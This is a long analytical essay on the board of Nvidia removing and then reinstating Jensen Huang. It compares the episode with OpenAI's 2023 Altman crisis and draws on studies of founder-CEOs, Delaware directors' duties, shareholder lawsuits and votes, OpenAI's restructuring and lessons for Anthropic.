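Huang's defenders were more specific. In Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Compares Jensen Huang to Michael Jordan* (2026), Musk describes Huang eating street food with suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan whom he had known for decades. Musk said Huang "does the roles of several people" and understood the technology well enough to lead the engineers, some of whom had turned down better offers out of loyalty to him. In *Why Does Elon Musk Want Jensen Huang Back at Nvidia?*, Ruchica S (2026) reports that Musk also said important supply deals rested on Huang's handshake rather than written contracts.

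Other defenders praised Huang for more than his usefulness. *Jensen Huang Has Been Sacked by Nvidia* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the investor Bill Ackman calling him an "incredible human" and Shaun Maguire, of the investment firm Sequoia, calling him "irreplaceable for America's AI leadership". Anderson reports that Ackman also accused the directors of failing in their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. The podcaster Jason Calacanis argued that founders have a special understanding of their companies and a courage that ordinary executives lack.

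Musk's argument is the best of these because it can be checked. A supplier may well favour a friend in a shortage, and a new chief executive cannot quickly replace a friendship of twenty years. But Musk named no employee who had stayed out of loyalty, and the claim about handshake deals is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which listed about $50 billion of supply commitments in late 2025. If some vital deals really are unwritten, the obvious remedy is to put them in writing, and Huang could do that more easily than anyone.

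At a Semafor event on 16 November, the interviewer pointed out to Altman that the letter supporting Huang looked like a copy of the one Altman's own supporters had written in 2023. Altman declined to say whether Huang should return. Constantin quotes part of his answer: "Jensen has long been a hero of mine. Heroes have flaws." Altman added that he felt strong personal empathy for Huang and that it was hard to imagine the AI revolution without him.

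Critics could take "heroes have flaws" as a summary of the founder cult, because it reduces serious allegations to a hero's flaw. That would be a little unfair, because Altman did not ask the board to overlook anything. He also thought growing demand would keep the AI industry going, so he admired Huang without treating him as indispensable. He had reason to be polite too, since Nvidia had reportedly guaranteed about $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

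### What studies of founders and departures find

Defenders of founders can point to *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009), in which Rüdiger Fahlenbrach studied large American listed companies from 1992 to 2002. Founders ran 11 per cent of them, and those companies spent more on research and equipment than the others. A portfolio of their shares beat a comparable benchmark by 8.3 per cent a year. The advantage was 4.4 per cent a year after Fahlenbrach adjusted for industry and other features of the companies and their chief executives.

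That result also counts against the idea of a cult, at least among investors in the 1990s. Investors who worship founders should overpay for shares in founders' companies and earn poor returns, but these investors seem to have paid too little. The data end three years before Founders Fund made its promise, however, and attitudes may have changed since.

A comparison like Fahlenbrach's can mislead if the founders who did badly had already lost their jobs. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tried to correct for this in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2009). They used the number of people who founded each company and the proportion of them who had died, because both affect whether a founder is still available to run the company but should not otherwise affect its results. With this method, they estimated a larger benefit from having a founder in charge than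 they did with a simple comparison.

Young private companies show a different pattern. Noam Wasserman examined 6,130 American startups in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) and measured how much control their founders had kept, through the chief executive's post, the board or both. Each additional level of control was associated with a valuation 17 to 22 per cent lower. The gap may exist because founders who share control can attract more money and better managers, but founders of promising companies may also receive better offers to give up control.

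Unexpected deaths come closer to a natural experiment, because nobody times them to suit the company.

- Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), followed young Norwegian companies after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs. Sales fell by about 60 per cent on average compared with similar companies.
- Bruce Johnson and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985), examined 53 deaths at listed American companies. The average effect on the share price was close to zero, and prices tended to rise when the dead executive was a founder.
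- Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (2017), studied 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009. Share prices moved further in the later decades, in both directions.

The Norwegian companies were small, so their founders often did much of the work themselves, which no one person could do at Nvidia. The rise in share prices after founders' deaths is more relevant to a large company and suggests that some founders stay too long, but it is based on only 53 deaths, and only some of those were of founders. Some of the founders may also have owned enough shares to block a takeover, and Huang does not own that many.

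Quigley and colleagues come closest to addressing the dispute about cults, but their finding is consistent with both sides. Chief executives may have become more important, or investors may have come to believe that they are. Share prices reflect investors' beliefs, so the estimate that about a quarter of Nvidia's value depended on Huang's return also cannot show whether those beliefs were right.

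The studies make the defence of founders credible. Large listed companies seem to benefit, on average, from having a founder in charge, beyond the effect of the founder's reputation. But none of the studies shows that a particular founder is irreplaceable, and an average across hundreds of companies is a poor guide to one as unusual as Nvidia.

### Apple and Microsoft after their founders

Apple is the usual example of what happens when a board gets rid of a founder. As Newton tells it, the directors pushed out Steve Jobs, the company nearly collapsed, and he saved it after he returned in 1997. This leaves out most of the twelve years in between. John Sculley was already chief executive when Jobs left in 1985, and Apple's annual sales grew from about $2 billion to about $8 billion before Sculley left in 1993. The heavy losses came in 1996 and 1997, under later chief executives. Jobs did rescue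 the company, and a hired manager probably could not have cancelled so many of its products so quickly. But he had also spent a decade running other companies, so the episode does not clearly show that boards should never remove a founder.

Thornhill points out that some big tech companies have made a striking success of moving from founder mode to manager mode, and Apple's record after Jobs left for good supports him. Apple was worth about $350 billion when Tim Cook became chief executive in August 2011, and $3 trillion by June 2023. The shares fell by less than 1 per cent on the day after Jobs resigned. Investors had long known that he was ill, so the share price already reflected much of the bad news, but they had also watched Cook run the company during Jobs's three medical leaves.

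Microsoft's record is more mixed. Bill Gates handed over to Steve Ballmer, a colleague of 20 years, in January 2000. Sales more than tripled under Ballmer, but Microsoft largely missed the smartphone, and its shares rose about 7 per cent the day he announced his retirement in 2013. Satya Nadella, who had joined in 1992, took over the following year, and Microsoft's value rose from about $300 billion to $3 trillion in ten years under him. *The Paranoid Architect*, an essay on leadership, contrasts Nadella's delegation with Huang's immersion in engineering detail and concludes that both approaches work. A board that judged managers by Ballmer alone might have concluded that only founders can run tech companies, and would have been wrong about Nadella.

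People remember Apple and Microsoft because they did well, and companies that faded after their founders left are less likely to be cited. A rough count in Gestión's *Por qué la “teoría del gran hombre” de Nvidia tiene fallas* (2026), a Spanish version of Thornhill's column, has founders running three of the ten most valuable listed American companies. Most of these companies therefore manage without a founder in charge, though three in ten is a high proportion if founders run only about a tenth of large companies, as they did in Fahlenbrach's sample.

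Cook and Nadella had both worked at their companies for many years and run large parts of the business before taking over. Nvidia has long-serving executives too, including Kress, its finance chief since 2013, but apparently none of them had practised Huang's job while he was still there. Apple and Microsoft are good evidence that a company can outgrow its founder with preparation, but weaker evidence about whether Nvidia could have done so in eleven days in the middle of a scandal.

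### Telling a cult from a correct estimate

One way to test the argument is to compare founders with hired managers who did similar things. Jayakumar recalls that McDonald's fired Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, and later recovered more than $100 million from him because he had concealed other relationships with employees. Intel's Brian Krzanich resigned in 2018 over a past consensual relationship with an employee. Neither got his job back. According to Newton, Reuters reported on the day Huang resigned that he had been involved with a second employee, yet Huang returned within two weeks.

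The money at stake explains this apparent special treatment better than admiration for founders does. McDonald's and Intel each lost about 2 or 3 per cent of their value on the day, so their boards could afford to be strict. Nvidia's directors faced a loss many times larger, and might have given way for a hired manager whose departure would have cost as much. Being a founder also did not save Kalanick, or Martin Sorrell, who built the advertising group WPP and left in 2018 during an investigation into alleged misconduct, which he denied.

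Another sign of a cult would be support that no evidence could shake. Some of Huang's supporters fit that description better than others. The open letter asked Nvidia to "bring Jensen back while an independent investigation establishes the facts", according to The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026), so its signers accepted in principle that the facts mattered. Anderson notes that the investor David Sacks conceded that breaking the law should have consequences. Primack (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the "cult of the founder"*, describes more worshipful supporters, the many founders and investors who see themselves in Huang and take an attack on him as an attack on them. They will find it hard to weigh new evidence.

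People could also want Huang back without admiring him. In *An odd definition of relief*, Jarvis (2026) was relieved at Huang's return but refused to forgive "his many sins and errors". Jarvis feared the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic more, and admitted to worrying about a retirement fund. Anderson, too, thinks that much of the campaign was self-interest presented as a philosophy of leadership. If so, "cult" is the wrong word for many of the people it is used to describe.

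The case for a cult is even weaker at OpenAI. Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return even though he had accused Altman of lying, so he was hardly a devotee. Some employees no doubt admired Altman, but money and fear could explain many of the other signatures.

Attitudes to succession are probably the best test of whether people worship a founder or value him correctly, because the two lead to opposite advice. Suppose that losing Huang would cost shareholders $1 trillion, and that a man of 63 has a 1 per cent chance in any year of dying or becoming too ill to work. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year, and a trained deputy who could halve the damage would be worth about $5 billion a year to shareholders, far more than any executive's salary. So the more valuable people think Huang is, the more urgently they should want somebody ready to replace him. Musk treats the lack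 of a replacement as a reason to keep Huang, and Huang told his staff after his return that Nvidia needs no succession plan. Shareholders who accept this either have too much faith in him or do not believe that losing him would cost them $1 trillion.

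## To whom an AI company's board answers

Nvidia's shareholders elect its directors and can vote them out over a missing succession plan. Nobody had that power over OpenAI's directors in November 2023. The two boards came under similar pressure but owed their legal duties to different people, so a good reason for one board to give way did not always apply to the other.

### A nonprofit's directors and a listed company's

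OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. In 2019 it created a commercial arm, also controlled by the nonprofit's directors, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before their profits and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

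Despite its large investment, Microsoft had no vote and no seat on the board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued directors who misused the charity's assets, but they rarely get involved in the choice of a chief executive. Musk, an early donor, took to trial a claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but the trial came in 2026, more than two years after control of the board had changed.

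Nvidia's directors answer to its shareholders. According to NVIDIA's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), each share carries one vote, every director stands for election every year, and a nominee needs more votes for than against. Shareholders re-elected all ten directors in June, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board* reports. At the same meeting, they went against the board's recommendation and approved a non-binding proposal on voting rules. In July, Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chair of Goldman Sachs, became the eleventh director.

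Every Nvidia director except Huang is independent under Nasdaq rules, but governance experts often want a stricter standard. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve for at most eight years, because after that they are no longer really independent. Five of the ten who voted to reinstate Huang had served longer. Harvey Jones, Tench Coxe and Mark Stevens joined in 1993, the year Huang and his partners founded the company, though Stevens was off the board from 2006 to 2008. Brooke Seawell joined in 1997 and Dawn Hudson in 2013. Coxe and Stevens were venture capitalists who had invested in Nvidia at the start. Stephen Neal, who joined in 2019, has a different tie to the company as chairman emeritus of Cooley, its longtime law firm.

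Neal was also the lead independent director, the post Nvidia had instead of a chair until Huang resigned. His duties included preparing board agendas with Huang, so at least on paper Huang did not control them alone. Nvidia defended its long-serving directors by saying they had seen the company through many kinds of market. That is a fair point about strategy, but less reassuring when the directors have to judge a man they have worked with for 30 years.

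### What the law asks of directors

Kahl explains that fiduciary duty has two main parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. Under the duty of loyalty, they must honestly put the company's interests ahead of their own and may not simply follow an outsider's instructions. Directors of a Delaware nonprofit owe much the same duties, except that the nonprofit's purpose takes the place of the shareholders' interests.

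Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and without a personal interest in it, even if it turns out badly. Courts defer because judges don't claim to know more about business than directors do, and because directors who feared a lawsuit over every mistake would avoid sensible risks. But in 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent when they agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting, with hardly any information about what it was worth. The state then allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do, so a shareholder who wants money from a director usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

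Nvidia's directors met Huang several times and consulted the government before they voted, which was much more preparation than Trans Union's directors did. A judge might think Nvidia's directors were careless not to wait for their own lawyers to report. But the shares had just fallen 14 per cent in a day, and courts make allowances for decisions that directors have to make quickly.

Directors must also oversee the company's compliance with the law. Since a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, Delaware courts have required them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and to act on the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely win these claims. In 2019, however, the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed over Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, because the shareholders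 had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Export controls are arguably as important to Nvidia as food safety is to an ice-cream company.

The day before Huang resigned, Tian (2026) applied this duty to Nvidia's directors in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*: "If they never asked him, that is the Caremark problem." Huang has since testified that the directors did not question him directly about his relationships until recently. This looks bad for them, but the legal duty is mainly about having oversight systems, and Nvidia had one. Its nominating and governance committee, which includes Jones, was responsible for trade compliance and for handling complaints about breaches of the code of conduct. The committee met three times in the last financial year and discussed trade compliance, among other topics.

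Shareholders would therefore do better to argue that the directors ignored warnings. They would need to find out what the committee heard in June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and what the committee did next. Kahl cites a precedent that favours the board. In 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed oversight claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded after being warned. Nvidia's directors opened an inquiry on the day Huang admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful.

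Courts are even more reluctant to blame directors for poor oversight of business risk. In *The Machine Must Be Fed*, Anderson (2026) points to how quickly Nvidia's commitments grew. Its promised purchases of supplies and manufacturing rose from about $29 billion in October 2024 to $390 billion two years later. Its guarantees of a partner's debts grew from under $1 billion to as much as $118 billion in the year to autumn 2026. Kress had reportedly been asking how Nvidia should choose these deals and value the guarantees, and Huang had disparaged her as a "reporting CFO". Anderson wonders what the directors were discussing meanwhile. They were taking some action, since Nvidia paused some proposed deals in August and told customers that scrutiny by executives and the board had increased. In any case, Delaware's courts treat how much risk a company takes as a business judgment. In 2009 they dismissed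 a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages, although the bank had needed a government rescue.

Kahl rightly warns against reading too much into this, because a company can have a bad board without its directors being liable. According to a New York Times report that Kahl cites, Nvidia dismissed its head of human resources, Michael Winston, in 2004, two months after he joined. Winston said he was dismissed for objecting to Huang's treatment of employees, and Nvidia later settled with him confidentially. Coxe, Jones, Seawell and Stevens were all on the board by then. Nobody has shown that they knew about the complaint, and it is too old to matter in court, but a shareholder deciding how to vote might reasonably want to ask them about it.

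### How much a falling share price should count

A fall in Nvidia's share price directly harms the shareholders its directors serve. The directors don't have to react to daily price changes, because Delaware law lets them pursue a long-term plan that shareholders currently dislike. But they would be failing in their job if they ignored a fall that may last.

Suppose the directors believed that refusing Huang would permanently cost shareholders a quarter of the company's value. Suppose they also saw a chance q, unknown to investors, that his return would lead to a disaster costing half of it. Refusing him would serve shareholders only if

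q × 1/2 > 1/4

which means a chance of more than one in two. A board would need to be very worried about Huang to reach that figure. The sum leaves out one important thing, since Delaware law does not let directors knowingly allow a company to break the law because doing so is profitable. If the inquiry finds that Huang helped restricted chips reach China, a high share price will be no defence for directors who knew.

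OpenAI's directors, unlike Nvidia's, had a duty to the mission, and OpenAI had told investors as much, so investors' losses were not in themselves a reason to take Altman back. According to the staff's open letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was at least a coherent position for a nonprofit, since other people might develop the technology more safely, though many readers in 2023 took it as proof that the directors were irrational. The directors asked Anthropic about a merger that weekend, and Anthropic declined. Nvidia's directors could not have defended letting their company collapse for the good of humanity.

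OpenAI's staff mattered to its board in a way that its valuation did not. If nearly all the researchers moved to Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission, the nonprofit would lose most of its influence over how AI developed. That was a proper reason for the directors to reconsider firing Altman, and probably a decisive one, unless they thought the world would be safer with the team broken up.

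Even Nvidia's directors can't cite the jump in the share price as proof that they were right to be satisfied with Huang. Investors were relying partly on the board's own announcement that it was satisfied, and they did not know what Huang had told the directors in private or what the lawyers had found so far.

### The case against Nvidia's board

Critics accuse Nvidia's directors of more than bad judgement. Their argument has four premises:

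1. The board had a standard, Nvidia's code of conduct.
2. It found that Huang had breached the standard.
3. It ruled out his return.
4. It then took him back without explaining what had changed.

Critics of Huang's return conclude that he is no longer accountable to Nvidia's board, or the board to anyone. In *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026), Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asks what constraints the board can now put on Huang's behaviour, and the governance specialist Charles Elson calls the decision "an abrogation of any accepted rules of business". CBS News reports that experts thought the reversal had undermined the board's credibility, and quotes one who saw a "lack of courage". Tian recalls stricter boards, such as Boeing's, which removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 over a consensual affair, and Hewlett-Packard's,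 which in 2010 forced out Mark Hurd, whose expense claims had hidden his involvement with a contractor.

The premises about Nvidia's code of conduct have become stronger since Huang's return. On 4 December Nvidia told regulators that its quarterly report would be late because it had found material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's financial checks serious enough that a large error could go unnoticed. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) quotes Nvidia's explanation that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (AsiaOne, 2026) includes the more specific statement that senior managers had "failed to report their relationships as required by Nvidia's Code of Conduct". Investors can also no longer rely on the auditor's earlier approval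 of Nvidia's controls.

The same notice described the directors' inquiry more broadly. The inquiry covers Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees, possible breaches of export law, and a relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former sales chief, and a former sales leader at Super Micro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. This answers one of Kahl's complaints, that nobody knew whether the inquiry included the conduct for which Huang had left. It also means the directors reinstated him while still investigating that conduct.

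Jones said that the board did "not intend" to reinstate Huang, which is slightly weaker than ruling out his return. People may honestly change their intentions, but investors were entitled to assume that this would take more than a few days.

The directors gave a partial explanation. Tian reports that on 18 November, the day after the call with investors, Jones told employees that the directors had acted over Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor". When they later declared themselves satisfied with his candour, they were answering their own complaint. The answer was weak, because a man who has concealed something for months does not become candid about the past in a few meetings, though he may convince people that he will be candid in future. The directors could have described what he had told them, what they had checked and what would happen if he misled them again. They gave no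 answer on the breach of the code. In *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026), Linda Ford of the Chartered Governance Institute makes the moderate version of the criticism, that boards may change their minds but shareholders will want to know what changed.

Tejal Patel runs SOC Investment Group, which represents union-backed pension funds with over $250 billion between them. In *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*, Patel (2026) argues that planning for a successor and managing dependence on one person are core obligations of a board, and that Nvidia's board did the opposite. Patel reads the 30 per cent jump as evidence that investors were dazzled by Huang, since nothing else about the company's prospects had changed. That goes too far, because a company's prospects depend partly on who runs it. The point about succession is much harder to dispute. If the board had had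 a credible successor ready in November, it would probably have faced a smaller fall in the shares and could have borne the consequences of refusing Huang. The directors' worst failure may therefore have been neglecting succession in the years before the vote.

Five days earlier, on the evening of 17 November, Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian had taken a very different view of the same board in *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (Henriques, 2026). They credited Jones with ruling out Huang's return and took that day's results as proof that Nvidia could flourish without him. They also mocked the standard remedies. Elson had blamed dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes, although Nvidia has none, and another professor wanted an independent chair, although Nvidia already had an independent lead director. Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian thought the trouble lay in the directors'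 character and how they worked. Their diagnosis has held up better than their confidence in the board. An independent chair was in charge when the board reversed itself, and Bomey reports that Sonnenfeld soon said on television, "This board should completely resign."

### Accountability to shareholders

The directors can reasonably reply that shareholders own Nvidia, were losing enormous sums, and mostly seemed to want what the board did. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Kahn that a board's job is to generate long-term value for shareholders and that, judging by the market's reaction, these directors seemed to have done that. If they had held out to protect their own reputation for firmness, they would have been putting themselves first. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, thought Huang's absence was doing the company more harm than his return would.

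This reply refutes the strongest form of the criticism, that the board betrayed the people it serves. It also explains why consistency is overrated in directors. A board that learns its decision is costing shareholders a lot of money should be willing to reverse it, even if it looks foolish for doing so.

It is weaker evidence that the board was accountable. Board accountability means that directors explain their decisions to those they serve, who can replace them if they fail. Giving people what they want is different, because a board can do it while telling them very little. Fried's standard was long-term value, but he cited only one morning's trading as evidence. By 4 December the shares were falling again, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026).

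Shareholders also disagreed with one another. A fund manager who needed the price to recover by Christmas and a teachers' pension fund that will own Nvidia for 30 years could reasonably want different things from the board, and investors who sell their shares don't tell the board what to do. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar told Kahn that many investors would welcome Huang back, but that his reappointment left open who was best placed to oversee the company's main risks. The directors could have asked the largest holders privately what they wanted, since in autumn 2025 Nvidia had contacted investors who together owned 34 per cent of its shares about governance and pay.

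OpenAI's directors had no such defence, because they served neither the staff nor the investors. They gave way to Altman's supporters only because those supporters could wreck the organisation meant to carry out the mission. They also explained themselves even less than Nvidia's directors did, giving no example of the lack of candour they had alleged.

### What happened to the directors

During the 2023 crisis, The Information's *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go* reported the terms of his return, and in the end only D'Angelo kept his seat. When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, OpenAI also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart. Sutskever left OpenAI altogether that May, and Murati followed in September. Summers, one of the directors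 who had overseen the WilmerHale review, resigned in November 2025 after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Nvidia's directors all kept their seats, and Jones remained chair. *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the company may add or replace directors. Adding directors would reduce the long-serving members' influence without anyone having to admit a mistake. Elson told Bomey that he would leave if he were Kress, but she was still finance chief on 4 December and signed the notice about the late report.

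Most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats within two weeks, although no outsider could vote them out, while Nvidia's directors have so far kept theirs despite facing election every year. OpenAI's staff demanded both Altman's return and the directors' departure, and they could enforce both demands by walking out. Most of Huang's supporters wanted only his return and had no further quarrel with the board once he was back.

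"Collapse of the board" is a fair description of OpenAI in 2023, where an almost entirely new group took over. It is inaccurate for Nvidia, whose directors abandoned their stance but stayed on the board. Critics who call Nvidia's directors weak have a better case, and weak directors may be a more lasting problem for shareholders if they stay. When Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement, it did not mention any plan for choosing his successor.

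### Lawsuits and votes

Shareholders were already suing Nvidia's directors before Huang came back. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a case in a California federal court that accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about Huang.

On 4 December, Rob Jennis, the trustee of a trust that owns Nvidia shares, challenged the reinstatement in Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026), his lawyers argue that the directors relied on the endorsement of a president who admitted knowing little about the intelligence, and that they knew this could not replace their own investigation. The lawyers also allege that the board "found that Jensen had lied to it for a year" before restoring him. The directors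 have not said this so bluntly in public. If the lawyers can prove it, the board will find it very hard to explain why it was later satisfied with Huang's candour. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang* adds that the suit also accuses Huang of breaching his own duties by concealing his relationship with Alice Huang.

Jennis's suit is derivative, so he is suing on Nvidia's behalf and any money would go to the company. Directors normally decide whether a company sues, so he must first show that at least half of them could not judge the matter impartially. With eleven directors he needs six, and Huang is an obvious one. The complaint cites each director's vote for Huang as evidence that the board "acts at his direction". That is close to circular, since Delaware courts do not usually treat a vote for a disputed decision as proof of bias. The directors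 can also reply that they turned Huang down five days earlier, which they would be unlikely to have done if he directed them. The long personal and business ties between Huang and some of the directors would be stronger evidence for Jennis.

He will also have trouble showing that the reinstatement harmed Nvidia, because its value rose by nearly $1 trillion on the day. That would be easier if a government penalty or a lost export licence could be traced to Huang's return. The investors suing in San Francisco don't have this problem. Some of them claim that Nvidia misled them when they bought their shares, and The Straits Times says those cases could cost the company more.

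Voting is a simpler remedy. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University told Huamani and Chan that shareholders "should demand a new board". Under Nvidia's rules, anyone who wants to nominate directors for the 2027 annual meeting must do so between 24 February and 26 March. A group of up to 20 shareholders that has owned 3 per cent of the company for three years can put candidates in Nvidia's own voting papers, but only two on a board of eleven. Three per cent was worth about $125 billion at the price just before Huang resigned, so in practice this rule is for the biggest investment funds. Other shareholders can nominate a full set of candidates but must pay for their own campaign. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026) points out that Huang himself may have qualified to use the 3 per cent rule while he was out of office.

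Shareholders can protest more easily by voting against individual directors. Jones and Neal are the natural targets, Jones because he announced both decisions and Neal because he led the independent directors when Nvidia had no chair. Patel's SOC Investment Group has published a letter questioning the board's oversight, and pension funds like those it works with often organise such votes. They would need to persuade the large index funds, which tend to support sitting directors when the shares are doing well.

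### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI has moved partway toward Nvidia's model since 2023. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have given up control. After months of criticism and talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the conversion on 28 October.

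The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group. Under the October deal the Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest. The deal also removed the old limits on investors' profits. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time, whatever percentage of the shares it holds. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to sell $110 billion of new shares to Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia. The sale reduced the Foundation's percentage but not its control of the board.

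| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The directors themselves | The Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | Shareholders, every year |
| Whose interests count | The mission | The mission, shareholders and others affected; on safety, the mission alone | The company and its shareholders |
| Who can sue the directors | Mainly attorneys general | Attorneys general, and shareholders | Shareholders |
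| Weight of a fall in the company's value | Little in itself | Considerable | Very great |

The attorneys general attached conditions. When OpenAI Group's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model it thinks unsafe. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. Most of the other directors sit on both boards, so if they used the Foundation's power to remove the company's board, they would largely be removing themselves.

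If OpenAI's directors lost confidence in Altman again, they would have to weigh financial consequences that the directors of 2023 could set aside. A complaint about his candour might count as a safety matter if he had misled them about safety tests, but probably not if he had hidden a financial interest. In the second case, they would owe shareholders real consideration. A fall in OpenAI's value would also reduce the money the Foundation has for its charitable work. A 30 per cent fall would have taken about $39 billion from its original holding. OpenAI's other shareholders still could not vote the directors out, so they and the staff would have to rely on lawsuits, persuasion and threats to leave.

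## Lessons drawn for Anthropic

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose ordinary shareholders cannot vote out most of its directors. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, two days after Nvidia's board refused to take Huang back and four days before the board announced his return. Commentators soon asked what Anthropic should learn from Huang, mainly whether the company could safely stay on bad terms with President Trump. The comparison with OpenAI raises the separate question of whether Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and keep him out.

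### Olson's argument

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of 24 November is mostly about politics, but it starts with governance. The week before, she had welcomed Huang's departure as a sign that the AI business was growing up and starting to hold its charismatic leaders to account. *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* (Whitehead and Nash, 2026) had expressed a similar hope, that the resignation might be a turning point in the governance of companies that build the most advanced AI. After Huang returned, Olson concluded that tech governance was "on life support".

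Her argument for Anthropic has three premises and a tentative conclusion:

1. Huang's loyalty to Trump paid off.
2. Amodei has taken the opposite line to Huang on open-weight models, on chip exports to China and in his dealings with the White House.
3. Anthropic now has public shareholders and owes them a duty.
4. So its founders "might want to reassess", and their principled approach to Washington will perhaps "need softening".

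Olson also expects Huang's return to help Anthropic's competitors. Open-weight models may get a boost, and Trump's lack of concern may embolden Huang over chip sales to China, even if he says less about them in public.

Several Silicon Valley investors were more optimistic, telling Olson that stronger Chinese open-weight models would only add to a market for mid-level AI that is already crowded and cheap. Anthropic could still thrive if drug developers, armed forces and finance firms pay a premium for its best models. Olson treats this as a bet that Amodei has to make, and points out that Washington affects the odds because it decides who gets advanced chips.

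### What friendship with the president is worth

The first premise is largely right. By Olson's account, Huang worked at his friendship with Trump. He put Trump on speakerphone at a conference, talked him out of regulating AI, and started using the word "superintelligence" as soon as Trump said he preferred it to "AI". When Nvidia's directors needed an assurance about security, the administration gave them one.

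But Trump's friendship did not fully protect Huang or Nvidia. American agencies still suspected someone close to Huang. Four days after he resigned, Washington restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies, a rule that *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) describes. The friendship also becomes less useful as Trump weakens, and Olson herself mentions his "mauling at the midterms".

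Huang's case is a poor guide to Anthropic's needs, because he wanted a board to give him back his job, whereas Anthropic wants to sell its models at home and abroad without interference. The harm Anthropic has already suffered from a bad relationship with Washington is better evidence. It quarrelled with the Department of War over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department blacklisted it. Trump called its bosses "leftwing nut jobs". Olson warns that Trump could restrict other countries' access to advanced American models, but according to Patience, Washington had already switched off Anthropic's top models for foreign users about five months earlier.

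Those serious losses support Olson better than Huang's return does, but they have not crippled the company. Patience cites an October survey of 1,684 IT decision-makers in which 68 per cent of companies used Anthropic, up from 61 per cent in July, although enthusiasm for spending more on it had declined. Investors also bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts despite the quarrel with Trump.

### Where Huang and Amodei disagree

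Olson's second premise is accurate, but it covers disagreements of different kinds.

| | Huang | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Champions them as cheaper and open to anyone to customise | Argues that they invite misuse, because nobody can monitor or control them |
| Advanced chips for China | Wants to sell them, to keep Beijing hooked on American technology | Wants stricter bans, so that Chinese developers cannot easily catch up |
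| The White House | Cultivates Trump as a friend | Warns of catastrophic risks and calls for global safety standards |
| What AI is | A "tool" | Possibly conscious, so Claude's usage policy protects it from abuse |

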